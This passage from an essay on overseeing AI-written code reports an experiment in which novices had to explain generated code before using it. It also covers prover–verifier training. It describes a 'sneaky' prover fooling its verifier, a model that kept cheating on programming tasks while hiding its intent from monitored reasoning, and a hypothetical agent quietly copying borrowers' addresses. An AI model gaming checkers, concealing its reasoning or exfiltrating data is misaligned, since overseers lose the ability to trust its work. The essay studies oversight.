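Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tried making people explain the code themselves, which in effect restored the gate that Spinellis worries is missing. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short programming courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular library for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build an application for enrolling in courses.

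A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely and could add its code with one click. The rest used the same model, but a window called the Explanation Gate blocked each sizeable piece of code until they had explained why it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, graded the explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, it asked guiding questions and the participant had to try again. Saying that a button adds a course to the list scored 1. To score 3, a participant had to describe cause and effect, such as that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it updates the list. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected explanations just restated the code or the request.

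The experimenter then turned off the AI and introduced a bug into each participant's application. The application no longer waited for the server's reply, so a course could appear in a student's list and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Average score for the application | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
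| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with the gate | 89.1% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

In the group with unrestricted AI, 77% failed to repair the fault, compared with 38% in the group with the gate (10 of 26, which the paper rounds to 39%). If the gate made no difference, a gap this large between two groups of 26 would arise in about 1% of experiments. The paper's overall test statistic is slightly higher than its counts imply, but recalculating it doesn't change the conclusion. The gate group took about 16 minutes longer to build the application than the unrestricted group, but still finished well before the group without AI.

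However, the gate's standard question may have made the gate look more effective than it was. The question was about how the code handled "state updates", or changes to the information the application keeps track of. The planted fault was in one of these updates, so participants had already practised thinking about the mechanism that later broke. Such practice is useful if a teacher knows which mechanism matters, but the oversight argument is about faults that nobody anticipated. A fairer test would plant faults in parts of the program that the question didn't cover.

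Sankaranarayanan also accepts that the interruption may have helped even without the explanation. A fourth group that had to wait two minutes before adding code would have tested this. All the participants were novices, and experienced programmers might gain less from explaining code they can already follow. In a workplace, people could also have another AI system write their explanations.

Among the people with unrestricted AI, the six who repaired the fault had asked the model for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. As in the Trio experiment, these people chose how to use the AI, so the randomly assigned gate is better evidence that explaining generated code teaches people something about it.

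*Epistemological Debt* (2026) distinguishes measures that build understanding from those that only limit the damage when understanding is missing. The gate is a measure of the first kind. A rule that lets a team undo any change within an hour only limits damage, since it works equally well whether or not the team understands the change.

### Training models to be easier to check

People can also change the work to suit the reviewer. Bainbridge thought that if operators had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed the operators could follow, even when this was not technically the most efficient approach.

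Researchers at OpenAI found that training a language model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. To address this, in 2024 they trained models in a prover–verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A stronger model, the prover, was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool, and the process repeated for several rounds.

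As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the game had used only a model as the checker. The helpful prover's solutions became clearer, but it answered fewer problems correctly than a model trained only for right answers. School mathematics is also a favourable case, because every problem has a known answer and a solution fits on a page. It is much harder to reward a model for making a 30,000-line program easy to check when nobody has a complete list of the program's faults.

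The sneaky prover shows that a model rewarded for a checker's approval may learn to produce work that checkers approve whether or not it is right. Other researchers at OpenAI found something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the visible reasoning of the newest models is becoming less reliable for oversight.

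Another approach is to reduce what people have to read. Djinnlang does this by leaving them little but the specification to review. An easier step is to make agents follow a team's usual conventions. In the Bangladeshi study, developers' understanding of generated code depended more on whether they had written it or shared its conventions than on seniority. A reviewer who knows that all the library's date calculations are in one file will at least notice when an agent puts one somewhere else.

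### Understanding the work and understanding the system

A person can understand work without understanding the AI system that made it. Lei and Ren simplified the Navier–Stokes proof without needing to know how OpenAI's model had found it. Conversely, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but this would not have told them whether a library program it had written charged the right fines.

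For review, understanding the work is usually more useful than understanding the agent that produced it. A proof is correct or not regardless of what produced it, and a librarian who knows the rule about closure days can find the mistake in a fine without knowing anything about neural networks. Knowing an agent's habits can still help a reviewer decide where to look. If the agent sometimes decides that breaking a requirement is "likely acceptable", the reviewer should compare the program with the specification line by line.

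Oversight covers more than finished work. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes it as auditing models for worrying tendencies before their release, monitoring their behaviour in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A perfect review of the library's program would show that the fines were right, but not whether the agent had copied the borrowers' addresses to another computer while it was working, since the copying need not have changed the program. Somebody would have to examine the record of what the agent did to find that out. Even if the record showed nothing wrong, the librarians couldn't tell from it what the same agent would do next month with access to their bank account.
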